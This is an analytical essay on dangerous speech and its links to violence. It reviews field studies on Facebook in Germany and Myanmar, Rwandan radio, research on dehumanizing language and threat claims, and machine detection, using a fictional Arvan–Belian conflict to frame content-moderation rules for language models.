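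Germany recorded 3,335 incidents against refugees between January 2015 and early 2017, including 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) asked whether Facebook had helped to spread this violence. They counted the weekly posts containing the German word for refugee on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party, and calculated the share of residents in each of 4,466 municipalities who were active on that page. Attacks rose more in weeks with many such posts, especially in municipalities where this share was higher. For two cities whose shares differed as much as those of Bochum and Hannover, the additional rise equalled about 35% of the average rate of attacks.

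Müller and Schwarz tested whether towns with many AfD users simply had more people inclined to attack refugees. Adjusting for the AfD's share of the vote made little difference, and the pattern also appeared when they measured Facebook use by activity on Nutella's page. Their strongest evidence is that the link between posts and attacks disappeared during eight major Facebook outages and 313 severe local internet outages. If attacks had been driving the posts, an outage should have reduced the posts but not the attacks.

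The local outages are weaker evidence than they first appear because few attacks would have coincided with them. An average municipality had 0.007 incidents a week, so if the affected places were typical, 313 local outages would have coincided with about two incidents even if Facebook had no influence. An estimate that depends on whether two attacks happened can't be very secure. The nationwide Facebook outages cover more attacks, since Germany had about 30 incidents in an average week, but there were only eight such outages. Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook helped existing hatred to spread, not that it created the hatred.

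Later evidence comes from Germany's NetzDG, a 2017 law that threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to delete obviously unlawful posts. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) found that the law reduced hate crimes against refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. This is more directly useful to a policy writer than evidence about outages, which also block harmless content. It suggests that deleting a category of posts can prevent some violence. However, the law covered speech that was already illegal in Germany, and many texts with hallmarks of dangerous speech are lawful.

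### A documented role in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The United Nations Human Rights Council had appointed an independent fact-finding mission earlier that year. In its 2018 report, the mission said that social media had played a significant role. It said that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hate, in a country where most users treated it as the whole internet, and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective.

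Facebook commissioned its own assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, and published it in November 2018. The consultants drew on interviews in Myanmar and a review of the company's policies. They concluded that some users were exploiting the platform to incite violence and that Facebook had not done enough to prevent it. Facebook agreed, and this admission carries weight because the company had good reason to dispute the finding if it could.

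Neither document estimates how much violence Facebook caused. The UN mission said this question still needed an independent and thorough examination, and it regretted that Facebook could not supply data on hate speech in Myanmar. An estimate would require a comparison, for example between similar townships that gained mobile internet at different times, or between weeks in which the same people could and could not see the posts. It would also have to account for the army's part in the violence, because soldiers acting on orders may behave the same way whatever they read online, while the posts make the public more willing to approve of what the soldiers do.

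Suppose investigators discover that Arvan officers ran a network of pages spreading rumours about Belians in the months before soldiers burned a Belian village. This shows that the officers used the platform and presumably expected it to help, but not that the soldiers would have spared the village without the pages. A company can remove the pages without proof that they led to the attack, since it would have good reason to stop armed men from using its product this way even if the effect were small. But nobody can use Myanmar to calculate how many attacks a given rule would prevent.

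### Changing norms without changing beliefs

Paluck's soap opera experiment in Rwanda had the strongest design of any field study here, because she randomly assigned listeners to programmes. The organization LaBenevolencija produced the programme about prejudice, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), which followed two fictional communities whose history resembled that of the Hutu and Tutsi. Its characters explained where prejudice comes from and how trauma heals, and showed listeners how people like themselves might behave. For instance, a boy and a girl from opposing communities fell in love and started a youth coalition for peace.

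The producers mainly hoped to change beliefs. According to *Reducing intergroup prejudice and conflict using the media*, the programme did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it did change their perception of social norms and their behaviour on matters such as open dissent, trust and cooperation. Paluck did not control how much people discussed the programme or empathized with the characters, and cannot say how much either contributed to the change. Rwanda's government also restricted open discussion of ethnicity, which may have affected what people were willing to say about their beliefs.

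The result fits some of the evidence from *The Birth of a Nation*. White audiences in the North and South applauded when the Klan rode to the rescue, so anyone in the cinema learned something about their neighbours' views. Ang thinks screenings may have helped people who already shared the film's racism find one another. Among the counties that received the film, those where violence followed had larger Black populations and more past racial violence.

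This is a problem for a policy based on hallmarks, which mostly describe claims about the out-group. For example, a post might report that every family on the east side of the valley has stopped speaking to Belians, and that people cheered when someone broke the windows of a Belian shop. The post doesn't dehumanize Belians or claim that they pose a threat, but it may do more harm than a crude insult if perceived norms matter as much as Paluck's results suggest. A policy should therefore also cover messages that present violence against a group as normal, popular or admired, while allowing journalists to report truthfully that a crowd cheered.

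### What each study varied

To test a hallmark, researchers would have to change that feature and keep the speaker, medium and rest of the message the same. Cao, Lindo and Zhong (2023) come fairly close in *Can Social Media Rhetoric Incite Hate Incidents?* by studying a single phrase, "Chinese Virus", in Donald Trump's tweets. They found that anti-Asian incidents rose more in counties that had supported Trump in 2016. The phrase ties a group to a disease, which resembles the hallmark of a threat to purity. But the speaker was the president, and he posted the tweets as the pandemic was closing schools and businesses, so we can't infer from the study what effect the same words would have from anyone else or at another time.

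| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Did it isolate a hallmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adena and colleagues | Access to radio, and who controlled it | Nazi support, denunciations, antisemitic acts | No, all political content changed together |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Reception of a foreign station; in the laboratory, which station students heard | Votes, graffiti, attitudes | No, the stations differed in many ways |
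| Ang | Arrival of a film | Lynchings, riots, Klan chapters | No, audiences saw the whole film |
| Müller and Schwarz | Facebook use, posts on a topic, outages | Attacks on refugees | No, they counted posts that used one ordinary word |
| Jiménez Durán and colleagues | A law on deleting unlawful posts | Online hate and hate crimes | No, the law used legal categories |
| UN mission and Facebook's assessment | Nothing | How people used the platform, and how the company responded | No, there was no comparison |
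| Paluck | Which soap opera people heard | Beliefs, perceived norms, behaviour | No, and the content was peaceful |
| Cao and colleagues | A president's use of one phrase, and local support for him | Anti-Asian incidents | Not fully, because speaker and timing mattered too |

The German Facebook study measured exposure to a topic, which is easy to mistake for exposure to dangerous speech. Müller and Schwarz call their weekly count a measure of anti-refugee sentiment, but it included any post on a far-right party's page that contained the word for refugee. Most of those posts were probably hostile, given where they appeared. Posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees, so the topic matters, but the study doesn't show whether posts comparing refugees to vermin led to more attacks than posts complaining about the cost of housing them. *Fanning the Flames of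 Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), the published version, adds that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports, but it doesn't test whether this language had an effect.

Laboratory studies of dehumanization can test the effect of a single expression, but only on attitudes or on choices made in an experiment. Field studies measure attacks, but they test the effect of access to a medium rather than of particular expressions. The evidence for a hallmark rule therefore has to combine findings from both kinds of research, which rarely overlap, and citing only the field studies leaves out the findings about hallmarks.

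### What this means for a rule about hallmarks

These studies don't show that hallmarks are harmless. The film, Nazi radio and much of the hate speech in Myanmar were full of them. But a company can't attribute the estimated effect of a broadcast or film to the hallmarks in it. Suppose a model refuses to write a leaflet that says Belians are rats, and the user asks for the same leaflet without that claim. The new version still says that Belians caused the drought and that decent Arvans should drive them out. We can't tell from these studies whether it is less dangerous. A rule that covers only dehumanizing words would allow it, which is a good reason to have the model judge the whole message and treat the hallmark as one piece of evidence.

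Average effects are also a poor guide because the effect of speech depends on the audience's earlier attitudes. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) found in *Social Media and Xenophobia* that the growth of the Russian network VKontakte increased ethnic hate crimes only in cities where nationalism was already strong. In a hypothetical case, forty Arvan towns have equal numbers of attacks on Belians before a broadcast. The broadcast raises attacks by 30% in ten towns with a history of such violence and reduces them by 10% in the other thirty, so the average effect is zero. A company that relied on a study pooling all forty towns would miss the danger in the ten. It would also be a mistake to apply an estimate from those ten towns to every user in the world.

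A company can respond by setting stricter rules for countries and periods in which violence has recently occurred, if it knows enough about them. When a model answers a stranger, it usually has no information about which kind of town the text is for, and most answers are seen only by the person who asked unless that person publishes them. The field studies examined messages that reached thousands or millions of people, so they support acting against accounts that produce such material for distribution more than they support refusing every private request in which a hallmark appears.

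Publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results more often than dull ones, probably makes the published effects too large. Suppose hostile broadcasts raise attacks by 10%, and a typical study has a margin of error of 40 percentage points either way. Only estimates above 40% will count as significant increases. If journals print only those, every published estimate will be more than four times the true effect, even if all the researchers were honest. Studies of rare events are especially prone to this problem. Researchers also tend to choose famous cases, and *The Birth of a Nation* is famous partly because people already believed that it had revived the Klan.

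Some unwelcome or surprising results do get published. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) found that assaults fell on days when many people went to see violent films, apparently because potential attackers were in the cinema. The study concerned ordinary screen violence rather than hostility to a particular group, so it doesn't contradict Ang. But it does show that disturbing content can have a different effect outside the laboratory than experiments suggest.

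Researchers cannot ethically send differently worded leaflets to Arvan villages and count the attacks that follow, but they can study the effects of removing content, as Jiménez Durán and colleagues did. If a platform began deleting dehumanizing posts in some regions several months before others, and left its other rules unchanged, researchers could compare violence in the two sets of regions. The platform would have to choose the order without regard to local tension and keep a record of what it deleted. The study would also need a very large number of regions, because most regions have no attacks in most months.

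## Recognizing dehumanizing language

Word searches are an unreliable way to find dehumanization, even though they make it look like the easiest of the five hallmarks to find. A search for words like "rats" and "vermin" also returns football insults and survivors' memoirs, and it misses a politician's joke that gives a man's weight in a unit meant for cattle. To tell these cases apart, a policy writer needs to know which comparisons have accompanied violence and how they affect an audience.

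### Vermin, microbes, demons and weeds

The most familiar kind of dehumanizing language compares people to animals. Not all such comparisons dehumanize, but the Dangerous Speech Project finds that speakers generally choose creatures that their audience considers repulsive, threatening or deserving of violence. In Rwanda, one military training operation was called "Operation Insecticide". Comparisons with disease are similar. The Khmer Rouge, whose soldiers killed more than a million Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, called their enemies "microbes", and one of their slogans began "What is infected must be cut".

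Calling people demons or monsters makes them seem stronger than humans, so it also implies that they are dangerous. Japanese propaganda in the Second World War called American and British leaders demons, and American posters demonized Japanese and German people. American newspapers had earlier described Black victims of lynching as monsters. Cardiff University's *How Dehumanization Works* lists terms that different newspapers used for one Black man, including "incarnate monster" and "unnatural monster".

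Other speakers compare people to floods or weeds. In 1914, when a ship brought 376 would-be immigrants from India to Canada, the *Vancouver Sun* printed a cartoon of a tidal wave in the shape of a man in a turban. Secret plans to drive Armenians out of the Ottoman Empire in 1915 referred to "malignant weeds". Radio broadcasts in Kenya in 2008 urged members of the Kalenjin ethnic group to "clear the weeds", meaning the Kikuyu. Widespread killing followed in the Ottoman Empire and Kenya.

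In 2006, the psychologist Nick Haslam added machines to the list by distinguishing animalistic dehumanization, which treats people as animals, from mechanistic dehumanization, which treats them as cold and unfeeling, like robots. He linked the animalistic form to hostility between groups and the mechanistic form to using people for one's own ends. Far more research covers the animalistic form, and the Project's guide gives no example of propaganda that calls people machines.

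Some dehumanizing language only implies a comparison with animals or objects. In 2017 Jair Bolsonaro, later president of Brazil, mocked a Black man by giving his weight in arrobas, a unit that Brazilian farmers use mainly for cattle. Ordinary verbs can have a similar effect. *When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) treats "processing" migrants as a comparison with goods, and "sheltering and feeding" them as a weak comparison with animals, because these verbs present migrants as passive.

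### Two effects on an audience

These comparisons could make violence easier in two ways. They could weaken moral concern, because people feel they owe less to something that isn't fully human. They could also make a particular treatment seem fitting. People exterminate infestations, so a speaker who calls a group an infestation can imply that its members should be killed without saying so.

The second effect depends on what people are compared to. Mendelsohn and Budak point out that comparing people to a flood suggests a stronger barrier, while comparing them to vermin or parasites makes extermination seem a plausible response. A reviewer who records only that a text compares people to something non-human misses this distinction.

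### Measuring dehumanization

In 2015 the psychologist Nour Kteily and colleagues published what became the standard measure of blatant dehumanization, the open denial that a group is fully human. Participants see the popular drawing of human evolution, in which five silhouettes lead from a four-legged ancestor to an upright human, and move a slider from 0 to 100 to show how "evolved" a group is. They first read that some people "seem no different than lower animals", according to the instructions reproduced in *Blatant Dehumanization of People with Obesity*. Because this suggests the idea to them, a low score is weaker evidence of dehumanization than a spontaneous remark. Scores also depend on which other groups appear on the same page, according to *Salience Matters*.

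In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) tested critics' suspicion that people who put a group near the ape end of the scale were just saying that they disliked it. They combined 120 studies with about 128,000 participants. Support for violence had a correlation of 0.35 with dehumanization and 0.16 with dislike. When they put both into one statistical model, only dehumanization still predicted support for violence. But the comparison was too easy a test for dehumanization, because most of the studies had measured dislike only as cold feelings, which are a weaker predictor than hatred, anger and prejudice.

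They therefore surveyed 3,773 more people in the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, the Palestinian diaspora and India, and also asked about contempt, anger, disgust, hatred and the target group's perceived immorality. Dehumanization still predicted support for extreme violence in all seven samples, most strongly among Ukrainians and least strongly among Indian Hindus.

Surveys like these can't show whether dehumanization or the wish for violence comes first, since someone who already wants an enemy dead may call him subhuman to justify it. In an experiment with 753 Americans, Landry and colleagues showed some participants an article and a video in which Russian soldiers disobeyed orders or expressed remorse. Those participants then rated Russian soldiers as more human, and their support for war crimes against the soldiers was about 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale. The material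 also made them dislike the soldiers less. In a statistical analysis, the change in dehumanization accounted for more of the lower support than the change in dislike did, but the experimenters could not change one without the other.

None of this measures how dehumanizing language affects the people who hear it, which is what a model policy controls. Experiments on this have had mixed results. In those that Mendelsohn and Budak review, animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration, and water metaphors increased support for a border wall. In another experiment, animal and vermin metaphors increased support for privately run detention centres, but only among participants who were already prejudiced against Latinos. The same metaphors made Republicans more opposed to the centres. Two further studies found that extreme metaphors pushed readers away from anti-immigration views,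 perhaps because people who notice a crude insult examine the argument more critically. As with Nazi radio, the effect seems to depend on what the audience already believes. The outcomes measured, such as support for a detention centre, are also far less extreme than support for killing.

### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) distinguishes harm that people do for gain from harm they think the victim deserves. In one of its five experiments, participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would get $2 million for it, and others learned that the man recruited poor young women into prostitution. The stranger was either "John", who was ambitious and imaginative but high-strung and insecure, or simply "a man".

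On a seven-point scale, average willingness to break the thumb for money was 3.90 for John and 4.64 for the anonymous man. Willingness to punish the recruiter hardly changed (4.13 and 4.04). The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), but the other experiments gave similar results. For instance, people who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians were more willing to accept drone strikes that killed them, while seeing less humanity in terrorists did not predict approval of strikes on terrorists. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, lists one successful replication from 2024.

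Rai and colleagues argue that someone who wants to punish needs a victim who can deserve the pain and understand it. This is a problem for the popular account of genocide, because many killers have believed that their victims deserved to die. However, the thumb experiment gave the stranger no name or personality and didn't compare him to an animal. The researchers deliberately defined dehumanization as a failure to recognize another mind, and they accept that comparing people to animals may also make them seem savage or contaminating.

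They also suggest that Nazi comparisons of Jews to rats may have done less to inflame officials than to reduce the German public's sympathy for the people being persecuted. If that is right, dehumanizing language matters most through its effect on people who condone violence, which is a good reason for the definition of dangerous speech to include them.

### Bloom's and Over's objections

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that cruelty often depends on recognizing the victim as human, because only a human can feel the humiliation of being treated like vermin. The psychologist Harriet Over adds that propagandists constantly call their victims things that only humans can be, such as "criminals" and "traitors". She and Florence Enock found that people who read animal slurs about a group attributed unpleasant but human traits to it, such as corruption and arrogance. Their alternative explanation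 is summarized in the title of their 2023 paper, *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*.

Landry and colleagues reply that dehumanization is a matter of degree. Committed Nazis knew that Jews belonged to the same species, but denied that they had the moral qualities of true human beings. On this view, dehumanization can also motivate punishment, because it makes the victims seem beyond reform. They also asked 1,180 participants who had given a group a low rating whether they meant it literally, and 59% said yes. Those participants supported violence somewhat more than those who meant it metaphorically, even after adjusting for dislike of the group. I would not put too much weight on the 59%, since people may stand by an answer they have just given.

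The debate matters more for a theory of violence than for a rule about language. Bloom is right that the word "rat" doesn't reveal what a speaker believes, but a reviewer can judge the treatment the word suggests without knowing the speaker's beliefs. Over's point matters more in practice because a text that calls every Belian a thief and a traitor treats Belians as fully human and may still be dangerous, so other hallmarks have to cover it.

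*Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) analysed words for mental states in Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. In the years before the Holocaust, the propaganda attributed less and less capacity for human mental experience to Jews, which is consistent with falling moral concern. After the killing began, it attributed more planning and intention to them. The researchers suggest that propagandists were now presenting Jews as demons, cunning but morally subhuman. They call the results suggestive, and Landry told Newsweek (2022) that much of the material is lost or untranslated, with especially little available from before 1933. Still, a reviewer shouldn't assume that a text is not dehumanizing because it describes the out-group as clever.

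### A test for reviewers

A reviewer can ask three questions about a text:

1. Whom does it describe, and does the writer endorse the description? A group matters more than an individual, unless the individual stands for the group.
2. What does it compare them to? The comparison may be explicit, or a verb or unit of measurement may imply it.
3. What do people normally do with such a thing? Comparisons that suggest removal or killing are the most serious.

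The first two questions establish whether the hallmark is present, and the third helps establish how serious it is. Whether a model should refuse also depends on the audience and the context.

| Text | Whom it describes | Comparison | What it suggests | Hallmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Arvan football fan calls the Belian team's defenders donkeys | Players, because they played badly | A slow animal | Replacing the defenders | No |
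| An Arvan historian quotes an old broadcast that called Belians lice | Belians, in someone else's words | Vermin | Extermination, which the historian is explaining | Quoted only |
| A Belian survivor testifies that guards called her family rats, and calls the guards animals | Her family, in the guards' words; the guards, in her own | Vermin; animals | Condemnation of what the guards did | Quoted, and not aimed at a group |
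| A newspaper reports a "wave" of Belians crossing the river | Belian migrants | Water | At most, a stronger border | Weak |
| An Arvan official jokes about a Belian councillor's weight in a unit for cattle | One man, as a Belian | Livestock | Ownership and use | Yes, implied |
| A leaflet describes Belians as an infestation of the valley's granaries | All Belians | Vermin | Extermination | Yes, serious |

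Small changes to these examples can alter the results. If the football fan makes ape noises at Belian spectators, he is targeting the group, and the comparison has nothing to do with how anyone played. If the survivor says that all Arvans are animals, she is describing a whole people rather than just the guards. Her anger is understandable, and a reviewer should take her experience into account, but her statement still has the hallmark of dehumanization.

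"Wave" is the metaphor reviewers will meet most often. Many writers use it without noticing, including writers who want to admit more migrants. A rule that treated it like "infestation" would flag a lot of ordinary journalism. The metaphor matters more when the rest of the text extends it, for example by saying that the valley will drown unless Arvans act.

Coded language is harder, because a reviewer may not be able to answer the first question from the text alone. Suppose a speech asks Arvan farmers to clear the weeds from the east bank before spring. This could be farming advice. But if only Belians live on the east bank and Arvan politicians have been calling them weeds for months, it is a call to remove the Belians. A reviewer who doesn't know the valley can't tell which meaning is intended.

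### Meta's list of comparisons

Meta's hate speech policy for Facebook and Instagram listed the dehumanizing comparisons it prohibited. Users could not compare people to insects, filth, disease or animals that a culture regards as inferior on the basis of race, religion, sex or another protected characteristic. The list also included specific comparisons with a particular history, such as comparing Jewish people to rats. Users could still quote such speech to condemn it or report on it.

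In January 2025 Meta revised the policy and renamed it Hateful Conduct. It kept the ban on comparing protected groups to animals and pathogens but dropped its bans on describing women as household objects or property and on calling transgender or non-binary people "it". Meta presented the wider revision as lifting restrictions on subjects of political debate, such as immigration and gender.

Most of the comparisons that Meta still prohibits suggest extermination, so the narrower rule keeps much of what matters most for dangerous speech. But describing women as property suggests that someone may own and use them. If Rai and colleagues are right that dehumanization mainly makes it easier to harm people for gain, companies have good reason to worry about this kind of comparison.

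A list helps thousands of moderators reach the same decision, but it will miss unexpected dehumanizing references, such as those to cattle weights or weeds. Meta's list also covers only attacks based on protected characteristics, so it doesn't protect people targeted for being journalists, although the dangerous speech framework allows an out-group to be defined by occupation. A language model can read the whole message and apply the three questions, using a list like Meta's as examples.

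### How well machines detect it

In 2020 Julia Mendelsohn, Yulia Tsvetkov and Dan Jurafsky published one of the first computational frameworks for dehumanization and applied it to years of *New York Times* articles. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier, 2024) explains that the framework uses a dictionary of 20,000 English words, rated for pleasantness and power, to check whether the words around a group's name are unpleasant or suggest weakness. The framework also measures how closely the group's name is associated with words for vermin and moral disgust. This can reveal patterns in a newspaper's language over decades, but it was not designed to judge a single message.

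Engelmann and colleagues collected passages from film subtitles and political forums, and two people labelled 918 of them. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.48 on the first 600 passages and 0.49 on the rest, which they labelled after discussing their disagreements. A simple detector based on keywords and unpleasant words found 75% of the dehumanizing passages, but only 24% of the passages it flagged were dehumanizing. A language model trained on hateful text and then on these labels found 55% of the dehumanizing passages, and 65% of the passages it flagged were dehumanizing.

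Their definition is broader than a dangerous speech policy needs, since it includes any strongly negative judgment of a group. They excluded retellings of dehumanizing incidents, which the first question of the test would also exclude. However, one passage they present as a more nuanced example their model found compares ending a relationship to pulling off a leech. The passage involves a person and an animal, but no out-group.

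Newer language models do better, though disagreement among people still limits how well anyone can measure them. Mendelsohn and Budak had about eight people judge each of 1,600 tweets on immigration for metaphors such as water, vermin and war. Agreement among these annotators was only 0.32, compared with 0.67 between the two researchers. The main analysis combined GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a measure of each tweet's similarity to typical metaphorical sentences. This method was most reliable on the cases that people also found clear. Given one tweet that at least 30% of annotators considered metaphorical and one that fewer did, it scored the first as more metaphorical about 73% of the time. With a cut-off of 80%, it did so about 87% of the time.

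It also detects metaphors rather than hostility. When the researchers applied it to 400,000 tweets, conservatives used all seven kinds of metaphor more than liberals, but liberals used them too. Some liberals were lamenting that the authorities hunted and caged migrants "like animals", and others were quoting politicians to criticize them. A company that blocked the highest-scoring tweets would therefore block some that defended migrants.

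*Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman, 2026) used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to label 2.86 million posts from the 2024 US election campaign. On a test set of 100 posts, the model found 91% of the dehumanizing posts, and 71% of the posts it flagged were dehumanizing. But a third of the test posts were dehumanizing, while the model applied the label to only about one in 200 posts in the full collection, so we can't use the 71% to estimate how many of those labels were correct. The definition of dehumanizing language was also broad here. One of its examples was the claim that immigrants in Springfield were eating people's pets, which doesn't compare anyone to an animal.

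The study also found that calls for action against a group, including detention, deportation and violence, were much more closely associated with claims that the group was a threat than with dehumanization. When dehumanization and calls for action appeared in the same running story, dehumanization came before the first call for action only 29% of the time. These patterns come from American election posts and don't show what causes violence, but a company that screened only for dehumanizing words would probably miss many of the posts that urge people to act.

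## Recognizing accusation in a mirror and other threat claims

Claims that an out-group is dangerous are harder to judge than comparisons with vermin, which serve no need, because people sometimes do plan massacres and others must be free to warn the victims. A policy on threat claims has to stop people from inventing plots without silencing anyone who has discovered a real one.

### From a propaganda note to a legal argument

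After the 1994 genocide, researchers working with the historian Alison Des Forges found a mimeographed note in Butare, a prefecture in southern Rwanda. Its anonymous author, who had evidently been to university, explained how to sway the public. In her history of the genocide for Human Rights Watch, Des Forges traced the advice to a 1970 book on the psychology of advertising and propaganda by the French social psychologist Roger Mucchielli. Mucchielli had wanted to help readers resist manipulation, but the note's author turned his analysis into instructions for manipulating people.

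One instruction was to create events that would make the propaganda believable. Another was "accusation in a mirror", which meant accusing the enemy of exactly what one's own side planned to do. Des Forges found no proof that Rwandan officials knew of this note, but they used both techniques. By her account, RTLM so regularly accused its rivals of what its own supporters were planning that Rwandans listened to the accusations to find out what those supporters would do next.

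Benesch brought accusation in a mirror into legal scholarship in a 2008 article that lists it among the techniques of incitement to genocide. In her summary of the article, Opinio Juris' *Vile Crime or Inalienable Right* (2008), she argued that incitement comes before genocide and may be a prerequisite for it.

International law punishes incitement to genocide only if it is "direct and public." In 2012 Kenneth Marcus, an American civil rights lawyer, went further and proposed that courts treat a false accusation of genocide as meeting the directness requirement, because he considered it an almost invariable sign that genocide was coming. He may be right that most genocides follow such accusations, but probably very few of the accusations lead to genocide, since people in bitter conflicts often accuse each other of it.

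Marcus uses "accusation in a mirror" only for false accusations that match the accuser's own plans, while Benesch later applied it to any claim that the target group poses a mortal threat to the audience. A reviewer can find a claim of mortal threat by reading the text, but a model almost never has information about the speaker's plans. It is therefore more practical for reviewers to look for threat claims in general, and to use the term "accusation in a mirror" only when the text also urges similar violence or there is outside evidence that the speaker's side intends it.

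### How Mugesera presented an attack as self-defence

In a November 1992 speech that later divided the Canadian courts, Léon Mugesera began by describing a danger to his audience. He told his Hutu listeners that armed men had summarily shot a Hutu man, and implied that the men were Tutsi. He then predicted much worse, saying "They only want to exterminate us," according to the translation that the Dangerous Speech Project quotes.

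He also denounced families whose children had left to join the Rwandan Patriotic Front, the rebel army. He said they should leave Rwanda while they could, because the time had come "for us also to defend ourselves". Human Rights Watch records that he asked why these parents should not be arrested and exterminated. A moment later he said he wanted their names on a list so that a court could judge them.

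The rebels Mugesera described were real and had invaded the country two years earlier. He claimed that their only aim was extermination, then extended the danger from armed rebels to parents who had stayed at home. "Defence" now meant killing people who were not attacking anyone. His reference to a court made part of the speech sound lawful, so a reviewer who saw only that passage might have taken it for a harsh demand for prosecutions. A Rwandan court eventually sentenced him to life in prison.

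Almost every legal system accepts self-defence as a justification for killing, but usually only against the attacker and only when nothing milder would work. Accusation in a mirror extends this justification to killing whole groups, without either limit.

A threat can make violence seem necessary, while dehumanization makes it seem acceptable. An Arvan who thinks Belians are less than human may feel no guilt about hurting them, but has no particular reason to do so today. One who thinks Belians will attack tonight has a reason to strike first, and may believe that any decent person would. He can believe in the threat without doubting that Belians are human, since only humans could plan such an attack.

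The threat doesn't have to be plausible to an outsider. Nazi propaganda repeatedly accused Jews of a murderous plot against all non-Jews, although Jews had no military force. In 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told senior officers that Germans had a "moral right" to wipe out a people "bent on wiping us out". He was speaking to men who were already carrying out the killing, so threat claims can also reassure perpetrators.

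### Purity, women and loyalty

The other three hallmarks also present the in-group as endangered, though not always by physical attack. A threat to purity may concern a culture or a political project. During the ethnic attacks after Kenya's December 2007 election, some Kalenjin called Kikuyu people "madoadoa", or spots, that had to be removed. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, wrote that Islam and multiculturalism were leading Europe to "cultural suicide".

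But people also fear for their culture in ordinary politics. A Belian teacher who warns that children will stop speaking Belian within a generation is describing a loss, and may well be right. Her warning takes on the hallmark if she says that Arvans corrupt the valley simply by living in it, because then the only remedy would be to remove them.

Claims of attacks on women and girls can quickly lead to violence. In Myanmar in 2012, rumours that Rohingya men had raped a Buddhist woman sparked riots. Some propaganda doesn't refer to a particular crime. In 2016 the Polish weekly *wSieci* ran a cover showing a screaming blonde woman in a dress made from the European Union's flag, with dark-skinned male hands tearing at it. Like *The Birth of a Nation*, the picture used an imaginary assault to represent a conflict between peoples.

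Real assaults also happen, and victims have to be able to report them, including when the attacker belongs to a vulnerable minority. A policy that treated every such report with suspicion would seriously harm women. The hallmark becomes clear when the writer moves from accusing one suspect to accusing all the men of his group.

Questioning in-group loyalty is the easiest of these hallmarks to miss because the text may never mention the out-group. The targets belong to the speaker's own group, and they can be in as much danger as anyone, as Hutu who helped Tutsi were in 1994. A classifier that first looks for an attack on a religious or ethnic minority would miss a list of Arvan "traitors". But accusations of disloyalty are common in peaceful politics, and an Arvan candidate who says a rival has gone soft on the valley's interests is only campaigning. The accusation is much more serious if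 the speaker suggests that traitors should be punished, or publishes their names during a period of violence.

### When the warning is true

A Tutsi who said early in 1994 that extremists were planning to exterminate her people would have been right, though she would have used much the same words as Mugesera. A model that refused to help both of them would have refused someone trying to save lives.

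The Dangerous Speech Project points out that true warnings can be dangerous. An accurate report that Belian gunmen are gathering in the hills could provoke an attack on Belian farmers who have never met the gunmen. A policy should still take account of whether a warning is true, because suppressing a true warning can get people killed and allowing a false one protects nobody. Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish true warnings from false ones.

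| Evidence | Suggests a genuine warning | Suggests dangerous speech | What a model can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Independent reports agree, and the accused have the means to attack | Records contradict the claim, or the accused have no weapons or organization | Historical claims fairly well; last night's events badly, even with a web search |
| Source | A named witness or document, with a place and time | An unnamed insider, or "everyone knows" | Whether the text gives a source, but seldom whether the source is honest |
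| Blame | Particular people, units or leaders | The whole group, including people who are unarmed | Usually clear from the text, unless the group's name is coded |
| Response | Leaving, hiding, or alerting police, observers or journalists | Striking first, driving people out, punishing those who refuse to join in | Usually clear if the writer states it |

A model should rely most on blame and response because it can usually judge both from the text, though neither is conclusive. A frightened Belian whose brother has just been killed may say that all Arvans are murderers while asking only for a safe road out. A careful propagandist can name a single villain and leave the audience to work out the response. Users can also make up sources, so a precise date and a named witness supplied by a user should count for less when the model can't confirm them.

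Accusation in a mirror is harder to recognize during war, because each side usually has real evidence that the other wants to kill its people. Mucchielli observed that someone who intends to start a war will proclaim peaceful intentions and accuse the other side of warmongering. But a government that wants peace will say the same. Both sides' accusations may be partly true, and both sides may still be preparing their own people for atrocities.

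Even the term "accusation in a mirror" can serve as propaganda. Suppose Belian leaders say that an Arvan militia is planning a massacre. The militia's spokesman can reply that this is an accusation in a mirror, and that Belians must be planning a massacre themselves. Such reversals can continue long after the killing has ended. A memorial museum that opened in Iğdır, in eastern Turkey, in 1999 presents Armenians as having committed genocide against Turks, which reverses the view most widely accepted outside Turkey.

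A model should apply the same questions to both sides, whichever side its developer's government supports, though the answers may differ. If one side asks for observers and the other tells civilians to burn a village, treating the two messages alike would not be neutral.

### Research on fear speech

Computer scientists have studied many of these messages as "fear speech", which the human rights scholar Antoine Buyse defined as expression aimed at instilling existential fear of an ethnic or religious group. The first large study, *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2021), collected messages from over 5,000 public WhatsApp groups that discussed Indian politics. Three annotators read each of 4,782 different messages that mentioned Muslims, and a majority judged 1,142 to be fear speech. One message combined invented history with a warning that three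 Indian states were about to become Islamic. It ended by saying that anyone who didn't forward it must be a Muslim, which pressured readers to spread it by questioning their loyalty.

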